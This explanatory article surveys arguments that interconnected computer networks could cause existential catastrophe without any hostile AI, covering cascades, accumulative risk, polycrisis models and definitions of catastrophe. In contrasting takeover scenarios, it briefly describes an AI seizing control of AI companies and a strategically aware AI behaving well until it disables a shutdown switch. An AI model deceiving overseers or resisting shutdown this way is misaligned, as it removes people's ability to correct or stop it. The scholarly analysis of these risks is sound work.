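# Existential risk from interconnected computer networks without a hostile AI agent

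## What the claim says and how it differs from a robot uprising

Computer networks run power stations, water pumps, stock exchanges, payment systems and factories. Existential risk from such networks is the possibility that their combined behaviour causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. In the takeover scenario, the best-known account of how computers might do this, one artificial intelligence (AI), or several acting together, seeks power and seizes it from people. A less familiar claim is that ordinary systems, each with a limited job, could together produce an outcome just as bad, although none of them resembles a person, wants anything or plans a takeover.

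The takeover scenario requires an agent, meaning a system that represents goals, models the consequences of its actions and chooses its actions accordingly. The claim about networks requires only many systems that affect one another. The risk it describes is called diffuse because no single system or person is its main cause. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. Its first category covers technology that comes from "a diffuse collection of creators", none of whom is accountable for the result. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened afterwards and reversed the damage.

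Regulators and economists more often speak of systemic risk, which has two meanings. In finance it means the collapse of a whole system through connected failures, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers on the second kind and concluded that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. They recorded the risks academics describe without judging whether they are plausible, so the review is evidence that academics often describe risk this way, but not that such harm is likely.

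### A grid, a market and a factory

One example involves three pieces of software running on a hot afternoon. A grid controller keeps the supply of electricity equal to demand. Every few seconds it measures the frequency of the current and signals generators to raise or lower their output, and if a line overheats, a protective switch disconnects it automatically. A trading system buys and sells contracts for power and gas, setting price and quantity faster than a person could read the screen. A factory scheduler uses customer orders and the price of electricity to set which furnaces run and when.

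These systems depend on one another. The scheduler reads a price that the trading system helps to set. The trading system forecasts demand, which depends partly on what the scheduler does. The grid controller uses generators that have sold their power in the market, and the crews who repair its power lines wait for parts that the factory makes. All the systems communicate over data lines that need electricity.

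Now suppose a power station goes offline. The price of electricity jumps, and schedulers in a hundred factories respond by stopping their furnaces. Demand falls below the forecast, the price collapses, and the schedulers restart all the furnaces within the same minute, just as the controller is cutting output. Every program did what its owner bought it to do. The example is invented, and real grids hold reserves that damp such swings, but it contains most elements of the claim.

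Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist, argued in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* that connected devices together meet the classic definition of a robot. They have sensors that collect data, processors that work out a response, and actuators that move things in the physical world. He concluded that people are building a "world-size robot" without realising it, one with no central brain, no single goal and no designer. He worried mainly about attackers, who do have goals. But he also pointed out that two systems, each secure alone, can become vulnerable when they interact, leaving no faulty part to repair.

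### The vocabulary of connected failure

The grid controller is an industrial control system, a set of computers, sensors and switches that runs physical equipment such as pumps, generators and assembly lines. It works through a control loop, a process that measures a result and corrects deviations, as a thermostat does. A loop can exist without anyone intending its result. For example, a market price regulates demand by rising in a shortage and falling in a glut.

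Electricity and communications networks are interdependent, meaning that each needs the other to work. Interdependence makes a cascade possible, a chain of failures in which each failed system overloads or disables the next. Many systems can also stop together without a chain because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw, which is called a common-cause failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on distinguishing the two, since several services failing at the same time does not show that one brought down another. The remedies also differ, because cutting links can halt a cascade but does not fix a thousand pumps that run the same defective software.

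AI adds to the components that networks share. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), AI agents built on similar models and overlapping data may converge on the same strategies even if the companies deploying them don't collude. The hundred schedulers that stopped their furnaces at once are a simple version of this problem. Critical functions also increasingly depend on a small number of cloud and model providers, according to the paper.

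Tight coupling describes links so fast and direct, with so little slack, that people have no time to step in between one failure and the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term central to his theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Some tightly coupled systems also have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In these systems, small failures will now and then combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

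The theory implies that adding safety devices can open new routes to failure, because the devices are themselves parts that interact with others. It also implies that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage, because complexity calls for operators on the spot who are free to improvise, tight coupling calls for strict central control, and no organisation can easily provide both. The theory explains why better components may not be enough, but it does not establish how large an accident can grow. Perrow's cases were plants, ships and aircraft, and his argument does not show that such accidents could end a civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki add that anyone who applies the theory to a particular use of AI has to show what the interactions are.

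The general fear of machines is much older. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Butler expected this to happen through people's growing dependence on machines they had to tend, which is closer to diffuse risk than to a revolt. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), made the worry more precise. He warned that if people rely on "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The diffuse claim extends Wiener's warning from machines built with a purpose to arrangements that nobody gave one.

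### How a network can work against people without wanting anything

Critch and Russell use an algal bloom to show that a self-sustaining process can injure people as a side effect. The bloom takes in sunlight and nutrients, grows, and sometimes releases toxins that harm swimmers. Saying that a network "acts against human interests" similarly means that it settles into a behaviour that harms people, but also that it returns to that behaviour after someone corrects or replaces a part.

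*TASRA* uses a short story to show how this could work. Scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about a person from public and purchasable data. Employers ask it whether an applicant is likely to face arrest in the next year. Innocent people who share traits with past offenders cannot find work, and more of them steal to cover basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and since unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more of the unemployed. The algorithm picks up news of the arrests from social media, and its next predictions about the same people are less favorable. Regulators try to ban the practice but struggle to build a case against the use of public information.

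No part of this loop is clearly the one to repair. An audit would find the predictions accurate, because they help cause the arrests they predict. If one employer stopped screening, the rest of the loop would remain. A rival algorithm trained on the same records would make much the same predictions. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often such loops occur, but it shows that a harmful loop can be stable without a bad actor or a malfunction. Systems engineers have made the same point about accidents. Sienicki and Sienicki, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, note that harm can come from interactions among components that all work as designed.

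This separates diffuse harm from a mere fault. When a stuck switch blacks out a town, replacing the switch ends the problem. It also separates diffuse harm from misuse, in which someone deliberately uses devices to cause harm. In October 2016, someone took control of millions of video recorders, webcams and routers and used them to attack Dyn, a company that provided a basic internet service, and Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline. The line between misuse and diffuse harm is not perfectly clean, though. As *Click Here to Kill Everyone* explains, the devices were insecure because neither their buyers nor their sellers had any reason to care, and arresting the attacker would not have changed that.

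People can also supply the agency that a machine lacks. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was planned over years by its makers and did no planning itself. Similarly, a government or faction with a plan could use a very capable AI with no goals of its own to cause a catastrophe. This could happen earlier than an AI takeover because the AI would not need to be as capable. The agency would lie with the user rather than the machine, which changes the remedy. Police, treaties and access controls can work on people, human conspirators have to communicate in ways that others may detect, and one person can direct only so many systems.

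Such a plot still has a culprit, so it counts as misuse. In the diffuse case people also make the decisions, but each manager plans for one company and each engineer for one plant. They may all do this well, but nobody has planned the combined effect.

### Two pathways and what each has to show

Harm of this kind could become existential in two ways. The networks could fail together and civilisation not recover (the collapse pathway), or they could keep working, perhaps very well, while people lose the power to direct or stop them (the disempowerment pathway). *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between sudden catastrophe and slow, large-scale erosion. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on accumulating harms belongs mainly to the collapse pathway, and Andrew Critch's work on what he calls agent-agnostic processes belongs mainly to the disempowerment pathway.

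It is hard to show that either route poses an existential risk. Vold and Harris report that scholars disagree about how to define the term. Nearly all include extinction, and many also include the collapse of global civilisation or a permanent and drastic loss of human potential. They also distinguish direct from indirect risks. A direct risk must be able to reach everyone, as a gamma-ray burst might. Nuclear war probably could not, and if it caused extinction it would do so indirectly, through ruined land and years of scarcity. A failure of computer networks is clearly an indirect risk. A blackout kills some people quickly, but it could kill everyone only through hunger, disease or war, in places that depend on electricity to very different degrees.

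Sienicki and Sienicki set out the burden of proof step by step. For collapse, a local disruption has to spread through real dependencies. Safeguards have to fail, often because the disruption has disabled them too, as when a communications failure delays the crews who would repair the communications. Societies have to lose the ability to coordinate, which can happen while they still own the equipment and the skills. And then recovery has to be impossible, not merely slow. Failure to recover by some date does not establish that. Their probability accounting makes the last step visible:

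$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

*E* is an existential catastrophe, *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss once *C* has happened. For illustration, if *C* had a probability of one in ten and *Q* were 99 per cent, the first term would be one in a thousand. A person can therefore be very worried about a global infrastructure disaster and still think it unlikely to be existential. Most disagreement about the collapse pathway is about the value of *Q*.

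The second term covers outcomes that require no disaster, including disempowerment. People hand over decisions because automated systems are cheaper or better at them. Each transfer may be sensible, but people gradually lose the ability to contest the decisions, change the objectives or run things by other means, until they have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone falls well short of this. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the test is whether people could take a task back in practice, not whether they keep a formal right to do so. Critch and Russell compare the danger to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and must then protect the tree.

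Permanence is the weak point of this pathway as well. People have dismantled entrenched arrangements before, some after centuries. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain what would be different this time. Dependence alone is not enough of an explanation, since people also depend on things they govern reasonably well.

### What changes when nobody is plotting

A takeover can happen without humanoid robots or hatred. The 2023 essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines an AI that gains control of the leading AI companies and then defeats humanity with drones, viruses and other mundane weapons. No machine in the story looks like a person, but it is still a takeover scenario because the AI has an aim and plans how to achieve it.

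Vold and Harris reconstruct the reasoning behind such stories. It may be possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people may be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so those goals may conflict with human values. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and capability, so a wide range of systems would tend to compete with people for them. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or malicious. Vold and Harris consider this outcome a real but very unlikely possibility, and an indirect risk. They also note that the system might not need general superintelligence, since a narrow one could suffice if it ran a critical enough domain, such as stock markets or military decisions. This version is closer to the diffuse claim, but it still involves a single system whose aims conflict with human interests.

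*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) states the three conditions for a takeover most clearly. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people, including what would happen if they tried to switch the system off.

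The diffuse claim does not involve strategic awareness. It does not require agentic planning either, although some parts of a network may plan within their own small tasks, as AI agents now do. It requires only a weaker form of advanced capability. A factory scheduler need not be better than people at anything that confers power; it only has to be fast, widespread and in charge of something essential. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he put it at more than 10 per cent. Those estimates rest on premises about planning and power-seeking, so they are not evidence that diffuse risk is either high or low.

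| | Takeover scenario | Diffuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | One AI, or several acting together | Links among many systems, and the incentives of those who run them |
| Intent | The AI pursues an aim that conflicts with human interests | No aim covers the overall result |
| Need for high intelligence | High: the AI has to out-plan people and institutions | Low in each part; speed, reach and control of essentials matter more |
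| Speed | Sudden or slow; the AI may wait for a good moment | Seconds to days for a cascade, years or decades for disempowerment |
| Warning signs | The AI has a reason to hide them | Often in the open, but scattered among firms and agencies |
| Does an off switch help? | Yes, if people can use it before the AI prevents them | Partly: the process may outlast any one machine, and stopping everything cuts off vital services |
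| Does the danger fight back? | Yes, and it adapts to countermeasures | Not strategically, though owners and dependent users may resist change |
| Who can fix it? | Mainly the AI's developers and those who regulate them | Many operators, suppliers and governments, who have to act together |

The row about fighting back matters most because it raises an objection that anyone who believes in diffuse existential risk needs to answer. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. Similarly, an AI that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people move to stop it. Carlsmith therefore expects that people would normally notice and control such a problem long before it threatened humanity's future.

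The available answers are better for one pathway than for the other. A slow loss of control may escape notice because no single step looks alarming. Containment may fail because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an off switch works only if people identify the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. A power grid that feeds hospitals fails the last condition even if its operators can shut it off. Correction may fail because any company that slows down alone loses business to its competitors. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built but have found very hard to shut down or even regulate.

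These replies are weaker for the collapse pathway. Everyone would notice a continental blackout, and competition would give companies strong reason to end it. The argument for this pathway therefore has to rest on how fast the collapse begins and on physical obstacles to recovery afterwards. Carlsmith's objection largely holds for the period in between.

### Whether the network is itself an agent

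A sceptic might accept all of this and still say that the difference is only in terminology. A brain can plan even though its individual neurons do not. Likewise, if a network steadily produces an outcome and returns to it after repairs, perhaps the network is an agent, and diffuse risk is a takeover by something large and unfamiliar. Carlsmith allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting systems that do not plan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and suggests that fully automated corporations could become "group agents", with beliefs and motives distinct from those of their members.

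Two formal definitions make this checkable. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would go on switching exactly as before if its heater were rewired to cool. The thermostat together with its designers does count as one, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, the protective switches on a power line follow fixed rules and are not agents on their own. Together with the engineers and companies who redesign them over the years, they form a larger system that does adapt, though it adapts because it includes people.

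Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask whether treating a group as a single rational, goal-directed actor predicts what the group does. They exclude goals that every outcome satisfies equally, because anything can be described as having such a goal and the description predicts nothing. Some systems do qualify, including a common type of learning program with two parts, one that acts and one that scores the actions. The first part is trained to get good scores and the second to score accurately, so neither directly pursues the real reward, but the pair behaves as a single agent that does.

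Their simulation shows that the answer can also be no. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in all chose their pollution levels by vote. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and used a model with one agent per country to predict the new levels. They compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed no change. When the vote adopted the median preference, the model cut the error by 88.6 per cent. Under a rule that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it cut the error by 95 per cent. When each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. The citizens were the same kind of people in every run, so whether it was useful to treat a country as a single agent depended on how its citizens were connected.

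Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a system cannot be an agent, except in the empty sense, if its parts follow fixed rules that do not respond to changes in how the rest of the system works. The proof assumes that the higher-level description loses no information about the inputs. In the collapse pathway, a cascade through automatic switches fits the fixed-rule condition well. Such a cascade can black out a continent, but calling it an agent would not help anyone predict it.

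The sceptic has a better case on the disempowerment pathway. Companies do respond to each other, and an economy of them might pass a test of this kind with profit or output as its goal. But passing would show only a limited kind of agency, not strategic awareness. If governments installed a master switch for the whole network, a strategically aware AI would change its conduct in response, perhaps behaving well until it had disabled the switch, whereas the network of furnaces, prices and generators would carry on as before. Any resistance would come from owners and customers, whom governments could identify, argue with, compensate or overrule. The distinction is therefore more than verbal, because the two cases involve different behaviour and need different defences.

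The distinction may not be permanent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes capabilities that emerge from a group, such as a termite colony's ability to build a mound, from goals that emerge from it. A network could acquire such capabilities without such goals. Carlsmith observes that today's corporations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that fully automated ones would not. That restraint weakens as software replaces staff. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suspected that people would lose track of millions of AI agents whose joint behaviour nobody foresaw or intended. Such a system might begin as a diffuse risk and later come to plan as a whole, and the people who depended on it might not notice the change.

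## Arguments that many small harms could end in collapse

Carlsmith expects that people would notice a failing network and repair it. The main philosophical argument for the collapse pathway is that by the time they noticed, they might be unable to repair it. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems a society depends on, until another event causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

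The hypothesis connects the work of researchers who study disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses with the work of those who study human extinction. The two groups often dismiss each other's concerns. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about extinction, said in 2023 that the first group's concerns were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh replies that such harms could be the early stage of an existential catastrophe.

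She describes four stages, drawing on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. The first is a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effect then spreads through a network, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated responses. In the third stage the effect compounds, as when one system builds on another's faulty output, or the disturbance returns to its source and grows with each cycle. Here she cites Buldyrev's mathematical model of linked networks. The last stage is an abrupt transition, in which a small push changes the whole system, much as glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

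Kasirzadeh puts these stages in order but does not estimate how often one leads to the next. Most software bugs never get past the first stage. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so the hypothesis is hard to test for now.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called the perfect storm MISTER. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life by 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational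 public debate almost impossible.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. Small errors in AI systems worsen in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments, busy with crises at home, cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

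Much of this story depends on people who intend harm, which matters for a claim about networks without a hostile agent.

| Step in the story | Does it need people who intend harm? |
|---|---|
| Fabricated media and propaganda ruin public debate | Mostly yes, though ordinary recommendation software can spread them |
| Criminals exploit household devices, and small laboratories make pathogens | Yes |
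| Governments extend surveillance, and people censor themselves | Not necessarily, but it takes deliberate policy |
| Automation removes jobs and concentrates wealth | No |
| Trading programs amplify swings in the market | No |
| A coordinated attack cuts power on three continents | Yes |
| Markets crash, services stop and riots spread | No |
| Distrust slows repair, and AI errors reach hospitals | No |
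| Regional conflicts become larger wars | Partly: she mentions both desperation and opportunism |

The cyberattack is the most important of the malicious steps, but the hypothesis requires only a triggering event, which could also be an accident or a natural disaster. That event would still have to black out three continents, which an ordinary accident on one grid would not do. A flaw in control software that all the grids share is a more plausible trigger, and that would be a common-cause failure rather than a cascade.

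The ending is the weakest part of the scenario. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, but she gives no mechanism that would permanently prevent recovery. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the scenario gives reasons to raise *P(C)*, the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but provides little information about *Q*, the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards.

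She considers a similar objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as the modern world, where COVID-19 quickly went from a regional health crisis to a global emergency. This is a good answer to the suggestion that a collapse would stay local, but it doesn't show that a global collapse would be permanent. Most economies resumed growth after the pandemic.

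### Bales's polycrisis model

A second version of the argument relies less on a story. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines a "polycrisis", a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales makes some assumptions about the coming decades and asks what could follow. He assumes that power remains divided among many people and institutions, so that no single actor can defy everyone else, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. He also assumes that AI agents become common, but that none is insatiable like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. Because of this last assumption, the model does not start from the usual takeover scenario.

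The first of the model's three claims, which Bales labels HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Four of the seven he lists are forms of misuse: cyberattacks, intrusive surveillance, disinformation and weapons. The other three, which need no malice, are accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His point about accidents applies directly to networks. An AI could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause more damage, if it runs connected systems in which one failure stops everything.

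INTERACTION, the next claim, is that the harms together are much worse than their sum. If *H* measures harm, then for *n* kinds of harm

$$H(1, 2, \ldots, n) \gg H(1) + H(2) + \cdots + H(n)$$

The remaining claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the total is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

INTERACTION is the claim closest to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Bales proposes a general mechanism rather than going through the harms in pairs. He suggests that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others, and he describes four ways this could happen.

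- **The social contract breaks down.** Unemployment and inequality make people desperate to join the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of an alienated public. The conflict weakens the state. Bales draws here on the historical work of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
- **Crises exhaust society's capacity.** Money and staff that deal with one harm are not available for the next. At its peak, COVID-19 left British hospitals with little room for anything else. A run of disasters can also make people defeatist.
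- **Elites fail to act.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix a problem may be the last to feel it.
- **Public knowledge deteriorates.** Disinformation makes people believe false things and distrust true ones, while rapid change makes it harder to stay informed. They then struggle to agree on what is wrong.

These mechanisms require no malicious actor other than whoever spreads the disinformation. They also answer part of Carlsmith's objection, because they explain why people might see a problem and still not fix it.

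Bales mentions collapse only in passing, when he says that a society weakened by polycrisis would be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war. He focuses on three other routes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe. In the first, a few people or states gain extreme and lasting power. The second, which he calls systemic control loss, is an instance of the disempowerment pathway. The third is an AI takeover, which would be easier in a weakened society. His paper therefore gives more support to Kasirzadeh's claim that harms reinforce each other than to the claim that they could end in collapse.

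Bales argues that the model is plausible enough to deserve study, as NASA studies the ways a mission could fail, but he does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. He sets AI's benefits aside because, he argues, harms would dominate in the worst scenarios. That is reasonable for describing a bad outcome, but it means that nobody can use the model to estimate how likely that outcome is. Bales acknowledges that AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack or make governments more capable, and that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms.

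### A worked illustration: the repair backlog

Both arguments rely on the idea that damage can reduce the ability to repair damage. A small example with invented numbers shows what follows from this. Suppose that damage to a region's infrastructure arrives at 1 unit a month. Repair crews can fix 1.2 units a month when nothing is waiting, but each unit of backlog takes away 0.1 units of their capacity, because broken roads and telephones slow them down. If *B* is the backlog, it changes each month by

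$$\Delta B = 1 - (1.2 - 0.1B) = 0.1\,(B - 2)$$

This number is negative when the backlog is below 2, so the backlog shrinks, and positive when the backlog is above 2, so it grows. The distance from 2 increases by a tenth every month, so two regions that start with almost the same backlog end up with very different ones.

| Months | Backlog starting at 1.9 | Backlog starting at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
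| 0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 48 | 0 | 11.7 |

Soon after the fourth year, the second region's backlog passes 12 units and its repair capacity falls to zero. The backlog then grows by one unit every month, without limit.

The example reproduces Bales's claim about interaction. A region with no backlog can clear a shock of 1.5 units in about 15 months, and can do the same again years later. If two such shocks arrive together, the backlog is 3 and never clears. The example also reproduces Kasirzadeh's slow weakening. If the crews' basic capacity falls from 1.2 to 1.05 units, they still repair each month's damage on time, so nobody sees a difference. But the threshold has dropped from 2 to 0.5, so even a single shock of 1.5 units would now leave a backlog that never clears.

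The threshold disappears if neighbouring regions send help in proportion to need, adding 0.1 units of repair for each unit of backlog. This exactly offsets the lost capacity, so total repair stays at 1.2 and the backlog shrinks by 0.2 units a month. Even a backlog of 12, at which the crews alone could repair nothing, would clear in 60 months. Larger backlogs would shrink faster, because the help keeps growing after the crews have no capacity left to lose. Learning from failure can do more if each unit of backlog prompts people to add 0.15 units of capacity, because repair then speeds up as the damage mounts. The help has to grow with the backlog, since a fixed 0.3 units a month would only move the threshold from 2 to 5.

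The runaway result therefore comes from an assumption about repair, not from the accumulation of harms alone. This also makes Kasirzadeh's point about a connected world more precise. Past societies that collapsed had neighbours that kept functioning. If every region is in trouble at once, none can help the others, and the threshold returns unless people learn fast enough to make up for the missing help.

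### Whether a catastrophe has to be a single event

Some definitions of existential catastrophe seem to rule out an accumulative one, in which a long series of small harms ends in collapse. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

Ord's position is less strict than this quotation suggests. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects passages from his book *The Precipice* in which he allows for slow catastrophes. When the effects are delayed, as with climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. So he requires a decisive moment, but it need not be dramatic or cause immediate damage. In the backlog example, that moment is the month the backlog passes 2. Nothing remarkable happens that month, and repair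 capacity doesn't reach zero until years later.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also has a decisive moment, the event that finally triggers the collapse. She and Ord differ mainly about what explains the collapse. If a weakened society collapses after a modest shock, she would attribute the collapse to the years of weakening, because the same shock would have done little harm earlier.

A harder case is a loss with no decisive moment. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On this definition, a dictatorship that takes over the world could cause two catastrophes, one when it seizes power and another when the last chance of escape disappears. But suppose humanity suffers forty setbacks,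 each of which removes 3 per cent of the remaining expected value. Together they remove about 70 per cent, but none of them counts as an existential catastrophe because each removes only a small fraction.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions, and one of them handles this case. It compares two times instead of examining one event. A catastrophe has occurred between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

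$$E_{t_1} - E_{t_2} > \alpha\,(E_{t_1} - E_X)$$

Here $E_t$ is the expected value of the future according to the objective chances at time *t*, $E_X$ is what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent or 50 per cent as reasonable values for α. The forty setbacks add up to an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent. Greaves generally speaks of catastrophes as events and offers this definition as one of several candidates. The definition shows that the "single event" requirement is a choice about words, so the requirement gives no reason to think that gradual collapse cannot happen.

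### The debate on AI survival stories

The distinction affects how people estimate risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical limits could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical plateau), or society could ban the dangerous research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become that powerful, it could share human values, or people could reliably detect and disable systems that do not. To estimate the chance of disaster, one estimates the chance that each protection fails.

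Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, objects that a technical plateau would not protect people from accumulative risk. AI could stop improving and still spread through banks, ministries and armies, linking them in ways that make them fragile. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single powerful bank planning it. Before 2008, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, failures that might have led to stricter rules did not occur until the whole system was close to its tipping point.

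This also weakens the hope for a cultural plateau. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh agrees for decisive risks, but argues that some accumulative risks may not cause such an accident until it is too late. She proposes testing the system before it fails, as central banks do when they simulate shocks to see which banks would survive.

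The precautionary principle of avoiding policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm may also fail when applied to one decision at a time. If, for illustration, each of a thousand AI deployments had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of starting a catastrophe, each would look acceptable on its own, especially if it brought clear benefits, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent. Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not specify whether to judge one decision or all of them.

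In their reply of December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues say their model does include slow risks. It covers very long periods, and they would not call it a technical plateau if fairly weak AI caused extinction over hundreds of years. They concede that accumulating risk makes caution politically difficult, but they think an ideal decision-maker would still impose a ban at some point. They argue that each year of development makes the next year's harder to reverse, which counts as a drawback of continuing, and that the total risk must eventually cross whatever limit the principle sets.

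The reply keeps the model consistent, but if a technical plateau counts as one only when it also prevents slow catastrophe, evidence that AI has stopped improving is not enough to establish a plateau. Anyone using the model has to estimate accumulative risk separately. In *What are the odds?*, another commentary on the same article, Grossi (2025) raises a related concern about "linear" models of risk and argues that the relations between the layers of protection change the estimate.

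### The objection that societies adapt

Slow harm gives people time to pass laws, retrain workers, repair equipment and stop using systems that cause trouble. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) lists a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" as one of three common arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI. This kind of argument is especially strong against the accumulative hypothesis, because people could intervene at many points along a path with many steps.

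Several examples that support the hypothesis also support this objection. Bales uses COVID-19 to show how a crisis exhausts institutions, but those institutions survived. He also cites WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted Britain's National Health Service at a cost of £92 million, but the service recovered. Vredenburgh's central example is a banking system that failed badly, but regulators then made stress tests an important part of supervision. In each case people suffered a serious loss and then adapted, which is consistent with the learning assumption in the backlog example.

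One good reply is that people may not know they need to adapt while spare capacity hides the weakening. Another is that adaptation needs working institutions, and Bales's four mechanisms all damage them. A society that adapted well to one crisis at a time might do worse with five at once. These replies show how adaptation could fail, but not that it usually would. Showing that would require comparing how quickly harms erode the ability to respond with how quickly they provoke a response, which neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales attempts.

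Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which would make the hypothesis useless for preventing anything. Kasirzadeh accepts that the interactions are complex but argues that a model that includes them can guide monitoring. Separate bodies would watch each sector and share data on how disruptions combine, as financial regulators do for systemic risk. She also calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise recommends different tools for risks that follow a single chain of causes and risks that arise from feedback and interaction. However, monitoring would help only if people knew which measurements to watch, and that requires thresholds that Kasirzadeh does not define.

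Later work has mostly applied the distinction rather than tested it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it to classify systemic risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) extends it to jobs, arguing that a decline in shared prosperity could feed polarisation and eventually lead to a catastrophic transition. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) narrows the idea to harm that builds up through repeated conversations between people and AI, and describes its scenario as illustrative, "not evidence that such a trajectory occurs in every system". Kasirzadeh sees no reason to consider accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind. That may be true, but neither has ever happened, and the comparison leaves the probability of both unknown.

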